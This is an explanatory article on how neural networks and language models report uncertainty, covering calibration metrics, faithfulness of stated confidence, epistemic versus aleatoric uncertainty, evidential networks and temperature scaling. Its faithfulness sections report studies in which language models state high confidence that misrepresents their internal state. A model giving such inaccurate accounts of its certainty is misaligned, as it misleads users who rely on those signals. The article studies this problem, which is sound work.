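# Do neural networks and language models tell people how uncertain they are?

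## What does it mean for a model to report its uncertainty faithfully?

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the outputs fit a set of examples. Many networks output probabilities. A network that sorts photographs of moles might give 0.9 to "benign" and 0.1 to "malignant". A language model, the kind of network behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also works with probabilities, but its users mostly see sentences. Those sentences also convey a degree of certainty, through phrases such as "about 80% sure" or "I think", or through an assertion with no qualification.

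People use these signals to decide whether to check an answer, act on it or drop it. Whether they should rely on the signals this way is an old question in statistics and a newer one in machine learning. Meteorologists were already breaking forecast scores into components in the early 1970s. A signal can be faithful in one sense but not in others. A stated 80% might match how often such answers turn out to be right, match how often the model would give the same answer if asked again, or reflect how much evidence bears on the question.

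### How the probabilities arise

The last layer of a classifier computes one score for each possible label. The scores, or logits, can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Here zₖ is the score for label k, and the sum runs over all the labels. Taking the exponential makes every score positive, and dividing by the total makes the results add up to 1. In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017), Guo, Pleiss and colleagues follow the usual practice of taking the largest of these probabilities as the network's confidence in its answer.

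A language model applies the same function to text. Its labels are tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives an example with a vocabulary of four tokens. After "So long and thanks for", the scores for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, and softmax turns them into probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. The program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation for the next position. Whoever runs the model can divide the scores by a number, called the temperature, before applying softmax. At a temperature of 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to 0.59, and at 0.1 it rises to 0.95, although the model's weights are the same.

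The first stage of training, pretraining, uses billions of tokens of running text, mostly from the web. At each position the loss, which training minimizes, is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A probability of 0.44 gives a loss of 0.82, and a probability of 0.08 gives a loss of 2.53. The average loss is lowest only when the probabilities equal the true frequencies, a standard result that Guo and colleagues cite for classifiers, so there is some reason to expect the model's probabilities to reflect those frequencies. For a language model, though, these are the frequencies of words in text. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "Kigali is the capital of Rwanda" and "The capital of Rwanda is Kigali", which make the same claim in different words, so the claim's probability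 is split between them.

Post-training covers everything after that. Jurafsky and Martin describe instruction tuning, which uses examples of requests with good responses; preference alignment, which raises the probability of responses that human or automated judges preferred; and reinforcement learning on tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check answers and reward correct ones. These steps shift token probabilities toward whatever earned approval or reward, so a token's probability is no longer just an estimate of how web text continues. They also change how likely the model is to express doubt. In one of the textbook's preference pairs, the question is what malaria is, the preferred response is a definition from a health agency's page, and the rejected response is "I don't know what malaria is."

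### From evidence to the reader's belief

*Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) uses the question of which US television station first showed the Canadian reality series *To Serve and Protect* as an example of rare knowledge. Suppose that a model's training text included two pages naming the station (all the numbers here are invented). Asked twenty times, the model names that station twelve times and other stations eight times. A user who asks once gets the station's name with no sign of doubt, and so puts the chance that it is right at 95%.

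This example has four stages: evidence (two pages), an internal state (twelve of twenty answers agree), a message (an unhedged sentence) and a belief (95%). Here the uncertainty is distorted between the internal state and the message, but this can happen between any two consecutive stages.

A model's internal state can misrepresent the evidence. If the model had named the same station all twenty times because of two pages that copied the same mistake, its internal confidence would have been far higher than two pages can support. In a related failure, the internal state fits the evidence, but the evidence is out of date. Yang and colleagues give the example of a model trained before 2023, which may still favour Paris Saint-Germain when a user asks which team Lionel Messi plays for, although he has since left the club.

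A model's stated confidence can misrepresent its internal state. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that a network's activity contains the information needed to state confidence accurately, but that the network doesn't use it when generating text. In *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026) asked five small models from the Qwen2.5 family for a confidence from 0 to 100, and 13,121 of 15,000 responses were 90 or higher. They also offered the models a bet on the same questions, with one point for a right answer, minus two for a wrong one and nothing for passing. Answering has a positive expected score whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds, yet the models passed in 26.8% of the cases where they had stated a confidence of at least 90. Either the stated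 confidence or the decision to pass, or both, must be a poor guide to the internal state.

A reader can misinterpret a model's message or infer more from it than it contains. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question. The model's token probabilities give option C 0.46, but a person who reads the model's explanation for choosing C puts the chance that it is correct at 0.95. The correct option is A. Errors in the message and in the reader's interpretation can also cancel out, as when a reader who has learned to discount a model's overconfident claims forms a sensible belief from a bad message. So comparing the model's uncertainty with the reader's belief cannot show whether a fault lies in the message or in how the reader interpreted it.

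Papers on this subject often refer to a model's "epistemic state" or what it "believes". Here these terms mean something researchers can measure in the system, such as the share of repeated answers that agree, the probability of an answer's tokens, or a pattern in the network's hidden activity. They don't imply conscious belief, and the different measurements may not capture the same thing. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) applied three measures of internal confidence to the same written reasoning and found that how well the wording matched the model's confidence depended on the measure. This suggests that a model may have no single internal signal of uncertainty for its words to express.

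### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration compares a model's confidence with how often its answers are right. A model is perfectly calibrated if, for every confidence level p, a fraction p of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. For example, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

A finite test contains few answers at any exact level, so researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten or fifteen of equal width, and compare the averages within each bin. The expected calibration error (ECE) is

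ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accₘ − confₘ|

where N is the number of answers, nₘ the number in bin m, accₘ the share of those that are right and confₘ their average confidence. Suppose a model gives 100 answers. It gives 80 of them at 90% confidence, and 60 of these are right; it gives the other 20 at 60% confidence, and 12 are right. In the upper bin the accuracy is 75% and the gap is 0.15. In the lower bin the accuracy is 60% and the gap is zero. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.15 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.12.

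The absolute value in the formula hides the direction of the error, so an ECE of 0.12 could come from too much confidence, too little, or a mixture. ECE also depends on the choice of bins. For the same signal on the same 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues got 0.050 with fifteen bins and 0.034 with ten.

A more serious weakness is that a model can have a perfect ECE without helping users decide which answers to check. If it reports 60% confidence in every answer and is right 60% of the time, its ECE is zero. Such a model lacks discrimination, meaning that its confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones.

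The common measure of discrimination is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none. In the example above, there are 72 right answers and 28 wrong ones, which make 2,016 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 480 pairs, the wrong answer has it in 240, and the other 1,296 are ties. The AUROC is therefore (480 + 648) / 2,016, or 0.56, which is only slightly better than chance.

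The Brier score is sensitive to both properties. It is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

where pᵢ is the confidence in answer i, and yᵢ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better. It splits into reliability (a squared calibration error), minus resolution (how far the accuracy in each bin departs from the overall accuracy), plus a term that depends only on the overall accuracy. For the 100 answers this gives 0.018 − 0.0036 + 0.2016 = 0.216. Two other ways of attaching confidence to the same 100 answers show how far the measures can disagree.

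| Confidence attached to the same 100 answers, 72 of them right | ECE (ten bins) | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on 80 answers, 60% on 20 | 0.12 | 0.216 | 0.56 |
| 72% on every answer | 0 | 0.202 | 0.50 |
| 99% on every right answer, 98% on every wrong one | 0.27 | 0.269 | 1.00 |

The model that assigns 72% confidence to every answer has a better ECE and Brier score than the original, but its confidence is useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. Anyone who noticed the pattern in the model that assigns 99% or 98% could pick out every error, even though that model has the worst ECE and Brier score.

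Real signals can behave like the constant forecaster. On their 842 questions, Ghosh and colleagues compared the confidence that models stated in words with sampling agreement, after recalibrating both. Stated confidence had about half the ECE (0.037 against 0.070), but it stayed close to the average accuracy of 28% and had about half the resolution (0.032 against 0.064). Sampling agreement had the better Brier score (0.147 against 0.171). The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so these figures are weak evidence about current frontier systems, but ECE alone can mislead for models of any size.

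How much discrimination a model needs depends on its use. Yona and colleagues report that published AUROC values for factual questions mostly fall between 0.70 and 0.85. They simulated a well-calibrated model that is wrong 25% of the time. To reduce its errors to 5% by declining to answer below some level of confidence, the model would have to withhold 52% of its right answers at an AUROC of 0.71 and about 28% at 0.85. The share withheld became negligible only from an AUROC of about 0.95. Discrimination can also be lost before it reaches the user. In experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, the token probabilities of GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, had an AUROC of 0.75, while people who read its explanations achieved 0.59.

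### Faithfulness

A model reports its uncertainty faithfully when the report matches its internal confidence, whether or not the claim is true. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) defines faithfulness through the gap between that confidence and decisiveness, which is the probability a reader would assign to a claim based only on its wording. Some later work, including *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026), calls the same property "faithful calibration". This name can be confusing because ordinary calibration compares confidence with accuracy.

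If the model answers the television question with the same wrong station all twenty times and states it without hedging, the report is faithful but false. Yona and colleagues call such errors "honest mistakes" and think that only more knowledge can remove them. If the model's answers split ten and ten between two stations and it states one without hedging, the report is unfaithful, even if that station is right. A model that gives the same answer all twenty times but adds "I might be mistaken" also misreports its internal state, because it expresses too much doubt.

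The model that always reports 60% confidence can also be unfaithful. Suppose its internal confidence is 0.95 on half its answers and 0.25 on the other half, and its accuracy in each half matches that confidence. It is right 60% of the time overall, so its reports are perfectly calibrated, but none of them is faithful because none matches its internal confidence.

Yona and colleagues argue, partly on practical grounds, that a model's stated confidence should match its internal confidence, even though the internal confidence may be wrong. A model may lack the facts it needs to be right, but it already contains everything it needs to report its confidence faithfully. A faithful report also has a plain meaning. When the model says "I am confident", this means only that it would probably give the same answer again. Because a model can consistently repeat an error, a user who takes "confident"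 to mean "correct" can be misled even by a faithful report.

### Weight of evidence

The remaining standard concerns how much evidence a probability rests on. If someone has tossed a coin ten thousand times and half the tosses came up heads, 50% is the right forecast for the next toss. 50% is also a reasonable answer to a yes-or-no question on a subject the forecaster knows nothing about. The coin forecast rests on far more evidence, so one more toss would barely change it, whereas one relevant fact could move the other forecast to 5% or 95%.

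Researchers usually distinguish aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from chance or ambiguity in the thing predicted, from epistemic uncertainty, which comes from the predictor's lack of knowledge. More information reduces only the epistemic kind. Yang and colleagues give a fair coin as an example of aleatoric uncertainty, since no further data would improve on a prediction of 50%. They also note that the distinction has limits.

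A report meets this standard if the reader can tell how much evidence lies behind the number. Adding "from ten thousand tosses" to "50%" meets it, which the number alone can't do even when it is well calibrated and faithful. Some methods try to supply this information with a second-order probability, a spread of possible values for the probability itself. The evidence behind the number affects what a user should do next. A quick search may well settle the matter if the model's 60% for the television station comes from two stray web pages, but it will probably turn up more disagreement if the 60% comes from dozens of sources that contradict one another.

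## Can one probability show how much evidence lies behind it?

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished the probability of a claim from the weight of the evidence behind it. New relevant evidence can raise the probability, lower it or leave it unchanged, but it always adds weight.

Two coins show the difference. Nobody has ever tossed the first coin, while the second has landed heads 500 times and tails 500 times. For both, 50% is a sensible forecast for the next toss. What differs is the forecaster's knowledge of θ, the share of heads that the coin would give in the long run. Statisticians often represent such knowledge by a Beta distribution, a curve over all the values θ could have, whose height is proportional to

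θᵃ⁻¹ (1 − θ)ᵇ⁻¹

The mean of the curve, a / (a + b), is the probability of heads on the next toss. Every head adds 1 to a, and every tail adds 1 to b. If the forecaster starts both coins at Beta(1, 1), a flat line on which all values of θ are equally plausible, the first coin stays there and the second reaches Beta(501, 501).

| | Never tossed: Beta(1, 1) | 500 heads, 500 tails: Beta(501, 501) |
|---|---|---|
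| Probability of heads on the next toss | 50% | 50% |
| The same probability after one more head | 67% | 50.05% |
| Middle 95% of the curve for θ | 2.5% to 97.5% | 47% to 53% |
| Probability that the next two tosses are both heads | 33% | 25% |

The 50% forecast for a single toss doesn't show these differences, but the forecasts for a pair of tosses, in the last row, could reveal them. The pair forecasts differ because a first head is strong evidence about an untried coin but almost no evidence about a familiar one.

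### Chance and ignorance

For a coin, the epistemic uncertainty is the part that comes from not knowing θ, and of these two only the untried coin has much of it. The rest is aleatoric. Researchers usually measure both parts with entropy, which for a set of probabilities p is

H(p) = −Σ pᵧ ln pᵧ

where the sum runs over the possible outcomes y. Entropy is 0 when one outcome is certain. With two outcomes it is highest at 50%, where it equals ln 2, or about 0.693. Suppose that a forecaster has many candidate forecasts p, some more plausible than others, and that p̄ is their weighted average. Then

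H(p̄) = E[H(p)] + (H(p̄) − E[H(p)])

where E is the weighted average over the candidates. The left side is the total uncertainty. E[H(p)] is the uncertainty that would remain, on average, if the forecaster learned which candidate was right, and it counts as aleatoric. The term in brackets, called the mutual information, counts as epistemic. Alamri, Caprio and Brown (2026), in *Subjective Risk Decomposition*, trace this framework to work by Yarin Gal in 2016 and call it one of the most influential in the field.

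Both coins have a total uncertainty of 0.693. For the untried coin, this splits into 0.500 aleatoric and 0.193 epistemic, and for the familiar coin, into 0.6926 aleatoric and 0.0005 epistemic. Most of the untried coin's uncertainty counts as aleatoric, even though the forecaster knows nothing about the coin, because most values of θ would leave the next toss fairly unpredictable.

*Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) gives a purer contrast. A model looks at an X-ray and gives a 50% probability that the bone will need a cast. The scan itself might be ambiguous, in which case every candidate forecast is 50% and the whole entropy of 0.693 is aleatoric. Or the model might be unable to decide between two diagnoses, one that certainly requires a cast and one that certainly doesn't. The candidate forecasts are then 100% and 0%,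 each with zero entropy, and the whole 0.693 is epistemic. *JUCAL* (Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues, 2026) compares the first case to a group of doctors who all say they can't make a diagnosis, and the second to a group who make contradictory diagnoses.

### Networks that output more than one probability

An ordinary classifier outputs only the average forecast p̄. To split its uncertainty into two parts, researchers need a range of candidate forecasts, which they can produce in several ways.

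A Bayesian neural network has a probability distribution over its weights instead of a single setting. The developer chooses a prior, which gives the plausibility of each setting before training, and the data update it to a posterior. Each setting produces its own forecast, so the posterior yields a spread of forecasts. The exact calculation takes far too much computation for a large network, so developers rely on approximations. Heiss and colleagues note that the forecasts would be calibrated if the prior were correct, but in practice nobody knows the correct prior. A theorem also shows that the posterior converges to the truth as data accumulate, assuming that some setting of the weights reproduces the truth. Ahdritz and colleagues point out that this assumption is often difficult or impossible to check.

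An ensemble is a simpler method. The developer trains several networks on the same task from different random starting weights, averages their probabilities, and treats their disagreement as the epistemic part of the uncertainty. How much they disagree depends on decisions that have little to do with the evidence. Heiss and colleagues mention that some researchers recommend training each network on a different random sample of the data, which increases disagreement, while others recommend training every network on the full set, which should reduce it. The learning rate, batch size and method of setting the initial weights also affect disagreement, and developers usually choose them without considering this effect.

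Evidential deep learning is meant to get the spread from a single network. With two possible labels, the network outputs the a and b of a Beta distribution. With more labels, it outputs the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which extends the Beta and has one parameter per label. These parameters behave like counts of observations, and many papers use their sum, the pseudo-count, as the measure of evidence. In principle, such a network could output (1, 1) for a scan unlike any in its training data and (501, 501) for one that resembles a thousand ambiguous cases. One run of one network would then convey the weight of evidence directly. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, list sixteen versions of the idea published between 2018 and 2023.

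Other researchers replace the curve with a set of probabilities. The network in Manchingal (2025), *Epistemic Deep Learning*, assigns degrees of belief to groups of labels as well as to single labels, which gives each label a lower and an upper probability. A wider gap between the two means greater epistemic uncertainty. A forecaster using such ranges might give the untried coin 0% to 100% and the familiar one 47% to 53%.

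### Why evidential networks do not count evidence

An ordinary classifier can learn true frequencies by minimizing its loss. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) argues that a learner can't learn how uncertain to be about those frequencies in the same way. A learner can estimate a coin's θ from its tosses, but the coin has only one θ, so there is no sample of θs from which to learn how wide the Beta curve should be. The width describes the learner's knowledge of θ, and the training data contain no correct value for it.

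The loss functions in use make matters worse. A common design takes an ordinary loss and averages it over the curve that the network outputs. With squared error, for a curve with mean m and variance v and an outcome y of 1 or 0, the average is

E[(θ − y)²] = (m − y)² + v

The variance only adds to the loss, so the network minimizes the loss by making the variance zero. After three heads in four tosses, the best output is an infinitely narrow peak at 75%, the same as after 3,000 heads in 4,000. Bengs and colleagues show that this happens with every loss of the usual convex shape, including the logarithmic loss. A network that minimizes such a loss will express complete certainty about θ at any sample size.

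Another design averages the candidates first and computes the loss on the average. Jürgens and colleagues prove that for classification this loss depends only on the mean of the curve. Beta(1, 1) and Beta(501, 501) therefore receive the same score on every toss, and training does not favour either. When they trained 40 networks on the same 1,000 examples, changing only the random starting weights, the curve's parameters varied widely from run to run.

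Developers usually add a regularizer, a penalty that pulls the output toward a flat curve. Its strength is a number, λ, that they choose. This stops the curve from collapsing to a point, but Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, worked out what it produces instead. For a broad class of these methods, the ideal output for an input x is a Dirichlet distribution with the parameters

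α₀ + η(x) / λ

where α₀ is usually 1 for every label and η(x) stands for the true label probabilities. For a fair coin and a λ of 0.01, this gives 1 + 0.5/0.01 = 51 for each side, or Beta(51, 51). The formula does not include the number of training examples. The pseudo-count of 102 reflects the developer's choice of λ, and it stays the same with unlimited data. In experiments on real images, larger training sets made the networks more accurate while their epistemic uncertainty stayed almost constant. Their estimates of aleatoric uncertainty changed with λ, although the ambiguity of a picture can't depend on a training setting.

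For a single coin, setting λ to 1 divided by the number of tosses would fix the problem, because it gives the Beta distribution from the start of this section. Image classifiers have no such number because they rarely receive the same input twice. How many training examples are relevant to a new photograph depends on which photographs count as similar to it, an assumption about the world that the labels alone can't determine.

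Shen and colleagues found that two proofs in the original critique by Bengs and colleagues treat the entropy of an infinitely narrow curve as zero, when it is minus infinity. With this error corrected, one of the two theorems, about weak regularization, no longer holds. The formula above implies a stronger version of the other theorem's conclusion. The argument that spread only adds to the loss doesn't depend on either theorem.

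Jürgens and colleagues also compared evidential outputs with a reference distribution, which is the set of forecasts for one input that results from training an ordinary network separately on many fresh training sets of the same size. Its spread shows how much the forecast depends on the luck of the sample. They could build it only in a simulation, where they controlled the source of the data. The probability of a positive label varied smoothly with a single number x, and all training examples had an x between 0 and 0.5. They drew 100 training sets at each of three sizes (100, 500 and 1,000 examples). Without a regularizer, the loss that averages over the curve gave an almost invisible band of uncertainty. With one, the band was wider but still far from the reference, especially above 0.5, where there were no data. Changing λ over several orders of magnitude made little difference. Jürgens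 and colleagues do not regard the reference as the only correct measure, since it too depends on the kind of network and the training procedure. But it does meet the minimum requirement for a measure of weight, because it narrows as evidence accumulates.

Evidential networks nevertheless do well at spotting inputs unlike their training data, which is called out-of-distribution detection. This is the best argument for them, and their critics accept it. The task only requires a system to give the stranger of two photographs a higher number, so the absolute size of the number doesn't matter. Shen and colleagues show that the training objective is almost identical to that of existing detectors that push one score up for familiar inputs and down for unfamiliar ones. In their tests on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, a smaller λ consistently improved detection. At a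 λ of 0.0001, the ideal pseudo-count is about 10,000, regardless of the amount of training data. So a user can reasonably treat a low count as a warning that an input is unusual, but not as a tally of relevant cases.

The same team also tested a better-grounded way to produce the numbers. They trained several ordinary networks on different random subsets of the data, then trained one evidential network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. Its epistemic uncertainty fell as the training set grew, as it should, and it was among the best methods at detecting unusual inputs and flagging its own errors. The drawback is the computation needed to train the extra networks.

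### Several labels for the same input

One remedy is to collect more than one label per input, because single labels carry no information about spread. Suppose a model gives a large group of X-rays a 50% chance of needing a cast. Half of the scans will turn out to need one if every scan is ambiguous, but also if half clearly need a cast and half clearly don't. With one label per scan, no amount of data can separate these cases. If two doctors label each scan independently, however, they will disagree on half of the scans when all are ambiguous and on none when all are clear. Similarly, the forecasts for the two coins were the same for one toss but differed for a pair of tosses.

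Ahdritz and colleagues use this observation to define a standard they call higher-order calibration. For each input, the model outputs a mixture of candidate forecasts, such as "half at 0% and half at 100%". The model meets the standard if, within each group of inputs that receive the same mixture, the true label probabilities are distributed as the mixture describes. Ahdritz and colleagues prove that the model's aleatoric estimate then equals the group's average true aleatoric uncertainty, and that its epistemic estimate equals the spread of true probabilities within the group. The proof needs no assumptions about the process that generates the data, whereas the usual guarantee for Bayesian networks assumes that the model can represent the truth.

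Nobody can observe an input's true label probabilities directly, so in practice the standard uses k labels per input. Ordinary calibration is the case where k is 1. The remaining error shrinks in proportion to 1/√k, but two labels are enough for some purposes. For example, if uncertainty about a yes-or-no label is measured by 4p(1 − p), which runs from 0 to 1 and where p is the probability of "yes", the average aleatoric uncertainty of a group of inputs is twice the share on which two labellers disagree.

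Researchers tested the method on CIFAR-10H, a version of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with at least 50 human labels for each. They treated the distribution of those labels as the truth. They first trained an ordinary network on 45,000 other images with one label each, then sorted the CIFAR-10H images into 100 groups by the network's most probable class and the probability it gave that class. They used half of the images to estimate the mixture of human opinion in each group and the other half for testing. The estimates of aleatoric uncertainty became more accurate as the number of labels per image rose, and using more than two labels brought a significant benefit.

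The images with the highest ratio of epistemic to aleatoric uncertainty mostly showed objects at odd angles or in tight crops, which people recognized easily. A better model could presumably learn to recognize them too. The images with the lowest ratio were mostly blurred or otherwise unclear, and the human labellers disagreed about them. A few, including a picture of a cat in someone's arms, looked clear, but the labellers still disagreed about them.

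This method has a firmer basis than a pseudo-count, but it measures something slightly different. The epistemic part measures how far the model groups together inputs that are really different. It doesn't count the examples behind a forecast, and it describes a whole group, so a particular scan may be far clearer or more ambiguous than the average. The method also needs repeated labels, which are impossible to get in some subjects. A patient's illness, for example, has only one outcome, however many doctors predict it.

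### When more data does not help

Researchers usually define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that "can be explained away given enough data", as Alex Kendall and Yarin Gal put it in a much-cited 2017 paper. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (Young, 2026) proves that this definition conflicts with the entropy-based measure.

The proof uses a very small example that works like a machine with two buttons. Each press of button 0 lights a red or a green lamp with equal probability. Button 1 always lights the same lamp, which the manufacturer chose by a fair coin toss with result J. All the training data come from button 0, and the task is to predict which lamp button 1 lights.

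Button 0 behaves the same way whatever J is, so a record of a million presses of it contains no information about J. The best forecast for button 1 is therefore 50%, with a total uncertainty of 0.693. Anyone who knew J could predict button 1 perfectly, so under the entropy measure the aleatoric part is zero and the whole 0.693 is epistemic. A single press of button 1 would remove this uncertainty completely, but more training data, in the form of further presses of button 0, never reduces it. Under the definition it therefore can't be epistemic and would have to be aleatoric, which contradicts the entropy measure.

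The point also holds if button 1 is pressed only rarely. If one press in a million is of button 1, a record of ten thousand presses has only about a 1% chance of including it. More data can even increase the epistemic part. In another of Young's examples, which uses a statistical model of smooth curves, the epistemic part at an input outside the range of the data rose from 0.0115 to 0.0145 as the training set grew from 2 points to 32.

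Young therefore divides uncertainty into three parts: aleatoric uncertainty, epistemic uncertainty that more data of the same kind would reduce, and epistemic uncertainty that only data from a different source would reduce. A single epistemic score doesn't show which kind of data to collect. Calibration tests can't reveal the problem either. Across many such machines, button 1 lights the red lamp on half, so a 50% forecast is perfectly calibrated.

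The members of an ensemble can agree even when epistemic uncertainty remains. On a noisier machine, button 1 lights the lamp chosen by J only 90% of the time. The best forecast is still 50%, and the true epistemic part of the uncertainty is 0.368. Young considers networks that train on many simulated machines, each with its own J. These networks learn how button 1 behaves across machines but can't tell which kind they face. The forecast with the lowest loss is 50%, so every member of the ensemble converges on it and their disagreement vanishes. In an experiment with ensembles of eight small networks, disagreement fell from 0.231 after brief training to 0.00035 after long training, while the true value stayed at 0.368. To represent the uncertainty correctly, half of the members would have had to forecast 10% and the other half 90%.

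If the networks in an ensemble all train on one fixed dataset and have more adjustable weights than the data can determine, their forecasts for an unfamiliar input still depend partly on their random starting weights. Young proves for linear models that disagreement among the ensemble's members then grows with the size the developer chooses for those starting weights. That disagreement equals the true epistemic uncertainty only by coincidence.

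Real ensembles fall somewhere between these extremes, so their disagreement can still be useful despite the theorems. In Shen and colleagues' tests, an evidential network that imitated an ensemble detected strange images better than the standard evidential methods did. But the theorems do undermine the inference that networks that agree have learned from plenty of evidence, because ten networks may also settle on the same answer without it.

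### Is the distinction worth keeping?

The obvious defence against Young's example is that "reducible" always meant reducible in principle, by some data. One press of button 1 would settle the matter, so the uncertainty is epistemic. Young accepts that this removes the contradiction, but replies that in practice people use the word more narrowly, to mean reducible by more data from the usual source. Some systems respond to high epistemic uncertainty by requesting more examples from that source, and researchers often validate a new measure by showing that it falls as the training set grows. Under the broader meaning, the entropy measure still describes what the forecaster doesn't know, but a high value doesn't guarantee that more of the same data will help.

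Another objection is that the boundary between chance and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model. *Extending Epistemic Uncertainty Beyond Parameters Would Assist in Designing Reliable LLMs* (2025) observes that anyone who knew a coin's full physical state could predict its toss better than chance, so part of the uncertainty in even this standard example of chance would be epistemic. Heiss and colleagues give a more practical example. When a model uses only price and floor area to predict whether a house will sell within a month, there is a lot of apparent randomness, and much of it disappears once the model also has the location. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) makes the same point about richer models in general, but keeps the distinction between the two kinds of uncertainty.

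Keeping the distinction seems reasonable, because a boundary that depends on the model can still be definite once someone has chosen the model. *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) treats the distinction as central to choosing a risk assessment method and interpreting the results. Two engineers might arrive at the same probability of a flood next year, one from long records of a river's floods and the other from two years of records. The first can choose the height of a wall, but the second may do better to look for more records before choosing.

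Whether uncertainty counts as epistemic depends on the choice of model, which includes the choice of what to deploy. Suppose an ensemble's two members forecast 10% and 90%. If the developer plans to use one of them but hasn't decided which, their disagreement counts as epistemic uncertainty of 0.368. If the developer will always use the average, the system is a single forecaster that outputs 50%, and the same 0.368 is part of its ordinary entropy, which by convention is aleatoric. Alamri and colleagues conclude from such cases that no formula is inherently epistemic. They also cite Sale and colleagues (2026), who consider the distinction between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty sound and attribute its difficulties to the limits of current mathematical frameworks.

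Some practical evidence suggests that treating the two parts separately helps. The usual correction for an overconfident ensemble, temperature scaling, adjusts its total uncertainty with one number. The method of Heiss and colleagues uses two numbers, one to make each member's forecast more or less confident and one to increase or decrease the disagreement between members. On ensembles of language models adapted to classify text, it reduced the logarithmic loss by up to 15% compared with existing corrections, and an ensemble of five could outperform a temperature-scaled ensemble of fifty. This shows that the two parts can need different corrections, but not that either number measures the true amount of evidence, since the method tunes both only to improve the final probabilities.

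Neither part covers the possibility that the model's whole description of the problem is wrong. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this ontological uncertainty, a third kind alongside the usual two. The entropy calculation can't detect it, because every candidate forecast comes from within the same description. For the familiar coin, the narrow range from 47% to 53% assumes that the next toss will resemble the last thousand. If someone has since swapped the coin, those tosses are no evidence about the new one, but Beta(501, 501) stays the same.

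## How well do the probabilities of non-language networks match their errors?

A classifier's probabilities can match how often it is right even if they give no information about the evidence behind them. In 2005, Alexandru Niculescu-Mizil and Rich Caruana found that neural networks' probabilities usually matched their accuracy on yes-or-no tasks. In 2017, Guo and colleagues tested the much larger networks then in use and found that most gave probabilities that didn't match their accuracy.

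### The 2017 measurements

Guo and colleagues measured the average gap between confidence and accuracy (ECE) for image and text classifiers. The last column of the table shows the ECE after temperature scaling, a simple correction that their paper made popular.

| Task | Network | ECE | ECE after temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs, 100 classes (CIFAR-100) | LeNet, 5 layers | 4.85% | 2.02% |
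| The same photographs | ResNet, 110 layers | 16.53% | 1.26% |
| Web photographs, 1,000 classes (ImageNet) | ResNet, 152 layers | 5.48% | 1.86% |
| Bird photographs, 200 species | ResNet, 50 layers | 9.19% | 1.85% |
| News articles, 20 topics | Averaging network, 3 layers | 8.02% | 4.11% |
| Reuters articles, 8 topics | Averaging network, 3 layers | 0.85% | 0.91% |

On the small photographs, the ResNet, a 2015 design, was more accurate than LeNet, a 1998 design, but its average confidence was far above its accuracy. Most of the networks had an ECE between 4% and 10%. The Reuters network was one of the exceptions, but it made mistakes on only about 3% of articles, so its average confidence could not be far above its accuracy.

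Guo and colleagues attribute the overconfidence to the training loss, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives the correct label. The loss keeps falling after the network has the right answer. Suppose the scores for three labels are 2, 0.5 and 0, and the first label is correct. Softmax gives it 74%, and the loss is 0.31. Doubling all the scores leaves the answer unchanged but raises the probability to 94% and cuts the loss to 0.07. A large network can learn to classify nearly all its training images correctly, and it can then reduce the loss further just by becoming more confident. That confidence carries over to new images, where the network still makes mistakes.

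Late in one training run, the ResNet's error rate on new photographs fell from 29% to 27% while its loss on them got worse. A developer who chose the most accurate version would have chosen an overconfident one. Deeper and wider networks had a higher ECE, and so did networks trained with less weight decay, a penalty on large weights. Guo and colleagues do not claim that any of these changes caused the miscalibration.

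### Temperature scaling

The temperature setting that makes a chatbot's word choices more or less random can also correct a classifier's confidence. The developer sets aside some labelled examples, finds the temperature T that gives the lowest loss on them, and divides all later scores by T before applying softmax. Finding T takes a fraction of a second. For example, scores of 4, 1 and 0 give the top class a probability of 94%. With a T of 2, the scores become 2, 0.5 and 0, and the probability falls to 74%. The ranking of the labels stays the same, so the correction can't change the network's accuracy.

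On the image tasks, this single number worked better than more flexible corrections. When Guo and colleagues allowed a separate multiplier for each label, the multipliers came out nearly equal, so most of the miscalibration seems to have been uniform overconfidence. A still more flexible version overfitted the held-out examples and raised the 110-layer ResNet's ECE to 25.49%.

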